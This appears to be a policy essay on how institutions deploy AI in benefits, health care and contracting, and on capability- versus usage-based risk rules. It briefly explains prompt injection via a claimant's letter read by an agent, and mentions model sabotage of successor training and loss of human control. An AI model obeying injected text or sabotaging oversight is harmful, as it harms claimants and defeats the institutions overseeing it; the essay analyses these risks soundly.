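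The label was not binding. Lavingia passed the list to VA staff, and both he and the VA say people reviewed every contract before cancelling it. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Nobody outside the VA can tell how many of these the agency would have kept without the tool. The review may also have been hasty. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had a few hours and 255 characters to defend a contract.

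The VA can remove a wrong label without consequence until it cancels the contract. After that, the agency has to find a contractor again, and other work may have stopped in the meantime. "There's a lot of dominoes that go with canceling just one contract," Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight told ProPublica. ProPublica also reported that in 2025 the VA declined to say whether it would keep using the tool or to give lawmakers details of the cancellations, and that senators called for a federal watchdog to investigate.

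### One agent with many permissions

AI agents can do things like open files and send messages, as well as produce text. Knight's router was permitted only to send orders. An agent in a benefit office might read the incoming mail, correct an income record, recalculate the benefit and send a debt notice. One misread letter can then lead to a debt without any person handling the case.

Offices usually divide work such as handling invoices between people. Suppose one official approves invoices, another pays them, and each independently misses 10% of the false ones. Only 1% of false invoices would then get through. If one AI agent does both jobs, the figure could be close to 10%, because an agent that misses a false invoice when approving it has little reason to doubt it when paying it.

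Testing also gets harder as the number of permissions grows. Three permissions form three pairs, but ten form 45, so an agency that tests each permission separately will miss most of the ways they can interact.

Agents also make deliberate harm easier. Robodebt's program treated anything in the income field as a number. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as the same kind of text, so a sentence in a claimant's letter may work as a command. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. An attacker who once had to break into the records office may now only need to send it a letter. This lowers the minimum capability needed to cause harm, and each additional permission the agent holds lowers it further.

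### Different models, same mistakes

An institution might hope to avoid shared errors by using models from several companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are, using their answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public rankings of models. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer. Excluding the other questions keeps two good models from counting as alike just because both are usually right.

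| | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average pair chose the same wrong answer | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random level | 100% | 97.5% |

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, but also when they were more accurate, even if they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

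Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. In the simulation, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them were presumably unsuitable for the job.

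In another simulation, employers kept making offers until they had filled their posts, and shared models helped some applicants. Those who got offers tended to get several, so they more often ended up with an employer they liked. When the number of places is fixed, a shared error changes who gets a place but not how many people do. A benefit office has no fixed number of places, so the same error there can turn more people away.

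*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) questions the claim that models agree too much, because any such claim depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Suppose every model gets the easy half of a test right and has a 50% chance on each question in the hard half. Two independent models will each score 75%. Someone who ignores the difference in difficulty would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 62.5% of the questions, but the true figure is 75%.

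The objection is serious for *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74–0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. By its measure, two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, since only the outcomes would vary. The models' training data probably also included some of the answers. Kim and colleagues' measure is less vulnerable because it requires models to give the same wrong answer, though they acknowledge that some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

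If every office wrongly refuses someone, the harm to that person is the same whether the AI models erred because they were trained similarly or because the case itself is misleading. The cause does affect the remedy, because changing suppliers won't help if the case is misleading. Human officials might make the same mistake, but Kim and colleagues' data can't show whether they would, because human ratings served only as the correct answers for the résumés.

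Overlapping errors also make one model less useful for checking another. Suppose each case has one right answer and three wrong ones, and an office sends a case to an official whenever two models disagree. If the second model is wrong 20% of the time and its errors are independent of the first model's, it will repeat about 7% of the first model's mistakes, and the office will catch the other 93%. If the second model is instead wrong in half of the cases the first got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of that half, as in the second ranking, the office will catch only 70%.

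### Medicare's approvals

On 1 January 2026, Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Patients there need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures that did not previously require it (Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*). Six technology companies review the requests and may use AI to do so, but a human clinician must review every refusal.

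The companies earn a share of the savings when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, but lose that payment if the patient wins on appeal. The risk of losing it is a weak deterrent if patients appeal as rarely as the Dutch parents did. Even patients who win get the procedure later than they would have if the request had been approved at first.

Medicare did supervise the companies. Between January and March it wrote to four of the six about backlogs, missing paperwork and refusal patterns it questioned. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained these letters by suing. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the group's earlier release of about 1,000 pages also documents delays and reports of patient harm. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors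 and patients called the pilot "horrendous". These accounts make it likely that patients suffered, but they don't show how often, or whether the AI was at fault.

The best figures so far come from a study by Neprash and Barnett in *JAMA*, summarized in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). In the program's first six months, steroid injections in the spine fell by about 15% compared with other states, and the other targeted procedures fell by about 20%. The data cover all patients, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger. If Medicare patients had half of the procedures and nobody else's care changed, the fall among them would have been 30–40%.

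Medicare chose these procedures because they often do little good, so it probably wanted much of this decline. But a count of procedures doesn't distinguish the wasteful ones that the pilot prevented from those that patients needed. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden*, argues that the new requirements delay critical care for those who need it most. The count also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring permission, which might have reduced procedures just as much if clerks had read every request.

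In July the Senate voted along party lines against ending the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The pilot was still running in November.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further and lets an AI issue prescriptions itself. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in which adults with acne fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. Within 10–15 minutes, the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a first prescription. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how physicians will check the AI.

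| Stage | Patients | Review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Not stated |

From the second stage on, Nolla's prescriptions are binding. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that some patients have already received prescriptions. Because each stage has a minimum length, monthly sampling can't begin before about the end of December.

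The first two stages would probably miss a rare danger. Even if none of 500 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. The pilot's safety depends more on the AI's narrow permission. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Suppose that in the third stage the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a certain mistake in one of every 200. A 10% sample would then have a 41% chance of including at least one of that month's five mistakes.

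The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm. The company may therefore have to compensate an injured patient, which gives it a reason to prevent injuries.

In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to immediately suspend an earlier pilot in which the company Doctronic's AI renews routine prescriptions. The board warned that patients might stay on outdated treatments for months or years, and complained that nobody had consulted it. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state has since added more pilots, three of which appear in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*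 (2026).

Utah sets a higher standard for some of them. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the company Legion needs more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Its AI must also pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts or signs of mania.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that staged pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". This is accurate, but continuous review is not always better. The Citigroup trader clicked through 711 warnings, and a physician who studies one prescription in ten may find more mistakes than one who glances at all of them.

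### Institutions that need fewer people

All three deployments still give people a role in checking the AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that such roles could shrink until people lose control of their institutions. On its account, governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. As AI does more of the work more cheaply, competition pushes institutions to use it. People may keep their votes and legal rights but lose the influence that came from being needed.

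These losses can reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to weaken the laws that protect people. This could happen without any AI planning a takeover and without a sudden jump in AI ability. But the argument depends on AI eventually being able to replace people in most work.

The Dutch student grants office made this change on a small scale, through steps that each looked like a sensible saving. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government didn't need the labour of benefit recipients and treated them badly for years, yet a court case forced it to back down and refund almost everything it had collected. Legal rights can therefore protect people whom an institution doesn't need, at least while the judges and voters are human.

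Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares AI with electricity, which took decades to make factories much more productive because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. They expect people and organizations to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

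Narayanan and Kapoor's most relevant evidence is a list of about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as assessing the risk of crime or child maltreatment. They think safety is a major reason that most of these uses relied on decades-old statistical methods. Complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly depended on doctors having spotted the illness first.

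Slow adoption offers limited reassurance, because old and simple methods did the damage in Robodebt and Michigan. Adoption can also be fast. Utah's staged pilots fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, but at the VA one engineer went from starting the job to a working tool in two days. Narayanan and Kapoor cite trading curbs as an example of how regulation adapts, but those curbs were introduced after the flash crash had done its damage. They also report that in August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are too old to settle whether adoption is slow.

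### Better models and wider permissions

If an AI's set of decisions stays fixed, making it more capable almost always reduces the harm from its errors. Total harm can still rise if institutions respond by giving it wider permissions.

Utah's pass mark for acne prescriptions is a rate, so it allows more mistakes as the caseload grows. At 95% agreement, there would be 25 disagreements among 500 patients and 2,500 among 50,000. Keeping the number at 25 for the larger group would require 99.95% agreement. Not every disagreement is the AI's mistake, and some of those patients would otherwise go without treatment, which is also a harm. But an agency that checks only the rate will not notice the total growing.

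When a model takes over decisions that people already make, has narrow permissions and can do little damage with one mistake, greater ability probably reduces harm faster than permissions increase it. Prescribing acne medication comes close to this. The opposite is likely when cheap automation creates cases that nobody would otherwise have opened, as in Robodebt, or when one agent gets permissions that several people used to hold. In both situations, if better models make fewer mistakes but make the same ones at the same time, average harm can fall while harm in the worst years rises.

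The evidence for this judgment is thin. A proper test would compare the error rates of an older and a newer model with the same permissions in the same office. Researchers would also need to find out how many refusals under WISeR were wrong and how much each company relied on AI. Research on correlated errors has used quizzes and résumés, and it would need to study agents that change real records. Figures on how quickly institutions widen permissions as models improve are the hardest to find, because an agency can give an AI agent access to another database without telling anyone outside.

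## What capability-based risk thresholds measure and leave out

Developers can't easily see which permissions institutions give their models, so they tie their safeguards to what a model can do, which they can examine themselves. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the safety frameworks built on this idea also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

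### From a feared harm to a safeguard

The company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took version 3.4 of its framework into use on 8 July 2026. The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns chemical and biological weapons of known types, and it follows the usual sequence:

1. The company describes a threat model, meaning a particular way in which someone could cause harm. In this case, a person with a basic technical education makes or obtains a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and uses it.
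2. It names the ability that would make this possible, which is giving such a person significant help.
3. Testers look for that ability in new models.
4. The company decides whether a model has reached the threshold.
5. If it has, extra safeguards apply. They include classifiers (separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), protection against theft of the model, and rewards for outsiders who find a way past the classifiers.

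Stelling and colleagues describe the last two steps as an "if-then" relationship. If a measure of risk reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a set level too, and if they can't, the developer should pause. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) likewise describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as sets of capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on release. OpenAI was at the fourth step when it rated its Astra model's hacking ability "Critical".

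Safeguards need testing as well. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system met this goal in October.

### How Anthropic reached its research threshold

Another threshold in Anthropic's policy covers AI that automates AI research. The danger is that AI could speed up its own development so much that all the other threats arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic considers the threshold reached if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It also considers the threshold reached if the pace of AI progress doubles, or the company expects it to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

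Doubling progress here means making as much progress in one year as developers would normally make in two. If they normally triple their computing power each year and also make their methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled when a single year's gain reaches 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress.

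The company has struggled to apply this threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) said on its policy's web page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would have liked. It clarified the definition in April and revised it in July. The revised threshold doesn't apply if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much.

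METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check the conclusions properly. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and even people with access to it disagreed or were unsure about what it meant.

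On 10 November Anthropic told US regulators in a filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing concerns where the research is heading rather than a single model.

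For this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to check Claude's behaviour systematically and publish risk reports that an outside expert reviews. The policy recommends far more for the industry as a whole, saying that each developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither a state-backed team nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe.

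Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't, because it fears that a pause by one careful company would leave less careful ones in the lead. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards weren't ready. Under the current version, the company promises a delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, though it remains free to pause at other times. So a threshold can work as designed through the fourth step and still leave much of the fifth to the developer's discretion.

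### Compute and revenue as stand-ins

Abilities are awkward to write into law because testers can't measure them until a model exists and often disagree about how to do it. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is much easier to determine. It is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European threshold.

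| Law | Trigger | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must assess and reduce it |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Annual revenue above $500 million, for developers of frontier models | Developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |

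The revenue triggers spare universities and small companies the cost of compliance. They measure whether a developer can afford to comply and have little to do with how dangerous its model is.

Training compute tracks danger better than revenue does, but Toh and Jain call it a coarse measure whose link with a model's capabilities weakens as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take only 10²⁵ in just over two years. A fixed threshold would then exempt models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

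This has already begun to happen. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure covers all stages of training and calls this very bad news for proposed international agreements that would monitor only large computing clusters. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

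California's law still applies to Anthropic despite the disclosure, because it treats a company as a frontier developer once it trains one model above 10²⁶ operations. But a Claude model below that threshold is not a "frontier model" under the law, however capable it is. The lower European threshold still covers any model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

Kaplan was responding to a different proposal, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers often convert it into perplexity. At a perplexity of 8, a model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

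Loss tracks ability more closely than compute does, because better training methods lower loss even when compute stays the same. But loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a threshold. Loss and compute also describe only the model, so neither changes when an institution switches from using a model to draft letters to using it to approve pensions.

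### Why developers test the model first

The best reason for capability-based thresholds is that some harm can't be undone. Australia could refund Robodebt's victims and an exchange can cancel a trade, but nobody can recall an engineered virus. Because the correction rate for such harm is close to zero, waiting for a first disaster to reveal the problem would be dangerous. Stelling and colleagues note that older high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, which may not be possible here.

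*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, recommends different responses for different kinds of harm. It prioritizes prompt response and containment for harm that is frequent and spreads quickly. For harm that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and making sure people can take over or shut the system down.

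Testing before release matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with less than $200 of computing. The developer can't monitor, update or withdraw copies that other people hold, so its last good chance to prevent misuse is before it publishes the weights.

It also makes sense to put this duty on developers, because there are few of them and only they can change how a model is trained. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. A hospital that rents a model to summarize patients' notes cannot find out whether the model can help with weapons. The developer, however, cannot control how thoroughly the hospital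 checks the summaries.

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%. Many frameworks bind developers only loosely, using phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause.

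Those scores are for written commitments in earlier versions of the frameworks, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues find it unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to word their frameworks vaguely, since a vague framework is harder to break.

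### The same model in a different setting

A threshold sets a level of ability, but the developer chooses that level by assuming something about how people will use the model. Let R(a, x) be the expected harm from a model of ability a in setting x, where x rises as institutions act on more AI output with fewer checks. A developer that will tolerate harm of R\* looks at the present setting, x₀, and chooses the threshold a\* so that

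R(a\*, x₀) = R\*

If x then rises, a model just below a\* can do more harm than the developer was willing to tolerate. The model hasn't changed and would get the same test results as before, so the threshold still doesn't require extra safeguards.

Suppose a fraudster uses a model to try to falsify records once at each of ten offices that let AI update their files. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success and costs the office $5 million if it works, so the expected loss is 10 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $500,000. If 1,000 offices let AI update their files and the fraudster tries each one, the expected loss rises to $50 million. The chance of success would have to fall to 0.01% to bring the expected loss back to $500,000.

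How far the threshold should move depends on how quickly models improve at the task. If each generation of models multiplies the chance of success by g, and exposure has grown by a factor of k, the threshold should be lower by

log k ÷ log g generations

With k = 100 and g = 10, that is two generations. If each generation only doubles the chance of success, the number is between six and seven. Models considered safe for years would then need new safeguards.

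*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that capabilities are sources of risk, "not risks in themselves". Harm also depends on what attackers do and how vulnerable their targets are. The paper argues that risk assessments should include the context in which people use a system.

In one of the reviewed methods, analysts divide a scenario into the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step, and the size of the loss. They estimate these from past events, then ask experts how much a given AI model would change each figure. Suppose an attack has four steps, including getting past an official who reads the file, and each step has a 50% chance of success. The attack succeeds 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of the time. A better model that succeeds 60% of the time at each step raises this to 13%. If the office instead removes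 the official, the old model faces only three steps and succeeds 12.5% of the time. The two changes add almost the same risk, but a test of the model's ability would detect only the improvement in the model, not the removal of the official.

This multiplication assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. Jackson and colleagues warn that the assumption is rarely justified, because a model that is good at one part of an attack is often good at the others.

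Another method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. It can include an institution's defences alongside the model's abilities, and a regulator could set the threshold as a probability of serious harm. But a standard network can't contain loops, so it would have trouble representing events like the flash crash, in which a program's own sales made it sell faster.

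These methods are far from ready to replace tests of ability. The catastrophes they are meant to predict haven't happened, so nobody can check the predictions. Each model covers only a few scenarios, so it may underestimate the total risk. It also goes out of date as attackers and defenders adapt, and workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up. The research concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and leaves out administrative error. Benefit offices might be an easier place to start, because they have years of appeals and refunds to check a model's predictions against.

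Toh and Jain propose a simpler way to account for the setting. They would rate an AI system separately on its ability, its autonomy, the field in which it works, and its purpose and safety record, and the strictest rating would determine who may use it. A system of modest ability that controls critical infrastructure would then face tighter rules than an equally able one that teaches programming. The proposal is untested, and regulators would still have to decide which uses count as high-consequence, which may depend on the scheme. For example, a photograph in a benefits file may be trivial under one scheme but determine a family's income under another.

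### Margins and reassessment

Developers could respond by lowering their thresholds or adding a safety margin. Stelling and colleagues recommend margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A margin would also allow for some growth in exposure. If a developer sets its threshold at a tenth of the risk it will tolerate, and exposure doubles every year, the margin runs out after about 3.3 years, and someone has to be tracking exposure to notice.

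Safety margins are difficult to set even when they account only for a model's ability. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. The company dropped the fixed figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was not advanced enough to determine how large the buffer should be. The buffer was meant to allow for better models, and its size would not have changed as more institutions began to rely on them.

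A lower threshold also brings in more harmless models. To cover Robodebt's averaging formula, a developer would have to treat every spreadsheet as dangerous.

Anthropic's current policy does take some account of the setting. One of its "capability or usage" thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The concern is sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors, and perhaps later in government. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses use inside and outside the company separately and considers catastrophic harm from outside use less likely.

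The objection that thresholds ignore the setting is therefore too broad. But this threshold still covers only systems with some capacity for subterfuge, which a faulty formula lacks, and only harm on a far larger scale than Robodebt's. Anthropic deliberately limits the policy to catastrophic risks and deals with other harms elsewhere, for example in its rules for users.

The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and analyse each threat again, so it could take account of a government's growing reliance on Claude. Between reports, Anthropic has to publish a new analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or if it finds that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. A ministry's decision to let an existing model approve payments would not require a new analysis. The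 officer responsible for the policy reviews major contracts, which might bring such a decision to the company's attention, but an agency can also buy access through an ordinary account or another supplier.

Other developers' frameworks seem unlikely to do better. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 frameworks scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The World Internet Conference recognizes that tools, permissions and operating environments change what counts as frontier AI, and it calls for regular reassessment, but it doesn't specify which changes should prompt a reassessment.

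A rule based on expected damage would have to consider the setting, because officials can't estimate a model's damage without estimating who will use it and for what. They would also have to repeat the estimate as the model's uses changed. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft in which Anthropic proposed such a rule to the US Congress, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as an alternative to the $1 billion threshold.

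The EU AI Act takes some account of exposure. Under Annex XIII, the European Commission can classify a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, partly based on how many businesses and individuals use it. But the number of users is a poor guide to how much authority a model has. A million people asking a model for recipes give it less authority than a single benefits agency using it to stop payments to a million families.

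Developers often lack the information they would need to do better. Anthropic can measure how much of its own AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee it, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes such figures to inform the public. Anthropic has no comparable information about its customers. When a customer asks a model to classify a letter, the request can look the same whether an official will read the answer or a payment system will act on it.

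## Rules triggered by authority, volume and reversibility

An agency that connects a model to its payment system knows things the developer doesn't, such as how many decisions go out each week and how easily staff can undo a mistake. Lawmakers can therefore base duties on how an institution uses a system, regardless of how capable the system is. Several governments have begun to do this.

### Europe's list of high-risk uses

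The EU AI Act sets a compute threshold for general-purpose models, but its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, applies to AI systems of any size. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. A public body must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

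The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this entry broadly. A system is high-risk even if it only recommends a decision to a case handler. So is one that flags claims for a fraud check, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal even though an official makes the final decision. The Dutch risk classification model worked in almost exactly this way.

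These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force and postponed them.

| High-risk AI systems | Date the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for the listed uses, including public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
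| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The delay came partly because European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that developers could follow to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one standard had appeared by October 2026. An agency that installs a system in November 2027 and makes no significant changes to it could run it for more than two and a half years before having to comply. At the pace planned for Robodebt, the agency could open about two million cases in that time.

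### Would Robodebt's formula count as AI?

The list covers only AI systems, and Robodebt's program may not have been one. Under the Act, an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's preamble excludes software that carries out rules written solely by people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) also excludes "basic data processing", such as filtering a database or calculating an average from a survey, and predictions that only repeat a past average. Robodebt's program compared two records and divided an annual income by a number of fortnights, using rules its designers had written. On this reading, the Act's high-risk duties would not have applied to it.

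Robodebt could still count as AI under the same guidelines, though exclusion seems more likely. The guidelines include some expert systems, such as early medical diagnosis programs that applied rules supplied by doctors, and list matching and sorting among the operations such systems use. Benefit rules are a kind of expert knowledge, and Robodebt did match records. But a diagnostic program combines many rules to reach a conclusion about a new patient, while Robodebt repeated one calculation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

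Critics have found the boundary hard to follow. The legal blog Data Protection Report reviewed a draft in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) and found no obvious logic behind the examples. The Commission mentions logistic regression, a simple statistical method for estimating a probability from several factors, among established methods that can fall outside the definition. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the rights group Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that the method is covered when an agency uses it to decide who gets a benefit.

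The Act's list of high-risk systems is based on authority, but whether the list applies depends first on how the software works. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system takes an application, checks it against outside databases and generates a decision on eligibility. An agency that uses a machine-learning model for this has to meet the Act's requirements, but an agency that uses a cruder formula probably doesn't, even though the formula may be wrong more often.

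### Laws on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, avoids this problem because it applies whether or not a program is AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is close to a binding output. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a national law authorizes with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for benefit offices, since a parliament that wants automated decisions can pass such a law.

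An institution might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the computer produces. The Court of Justice limited this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend.

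The Dutch risk score would be a borderline case. It could delay a new applicant's money, but it did not determine officials' decisions. Where Article 22 gives people a right to human review, they have to ask for it, and few benefit claimants do.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took full effect for federal departments in 2020, is closer to a rule based on authority and reversibility. It covers software that assists or replaces an official's judgment, including programs that only follow written rules, so it would cover a Canadian version of Robodebt. Before launch, the department fills in a questionnaire that determines the system's impact level.

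| Level | Likely effect of a decision | Who may make it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The program alone |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The program alone |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person makes the final decision |

These descriptions cover the effect of a decision but not the number of decisions the system makes. A department could plausibly have put a debt of A$4,100 at level II, since the government can refund it, and then let the program issue 400,000 such debts. Departments also score their own systems. Good safeguards reduce the score by 15%, which can move a system from the bottom of level III to level II, where no person has to approve the result.

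In April 2025, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to treat AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, binding or other significant effects, for example on people's rights or access to government services. Agencies had a year to introduce testing, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal for high-impact AI, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing. Federal guidance has excluded programs that follow only human-written rules from its definition of AI, which leaves much the same gap as in Europe.

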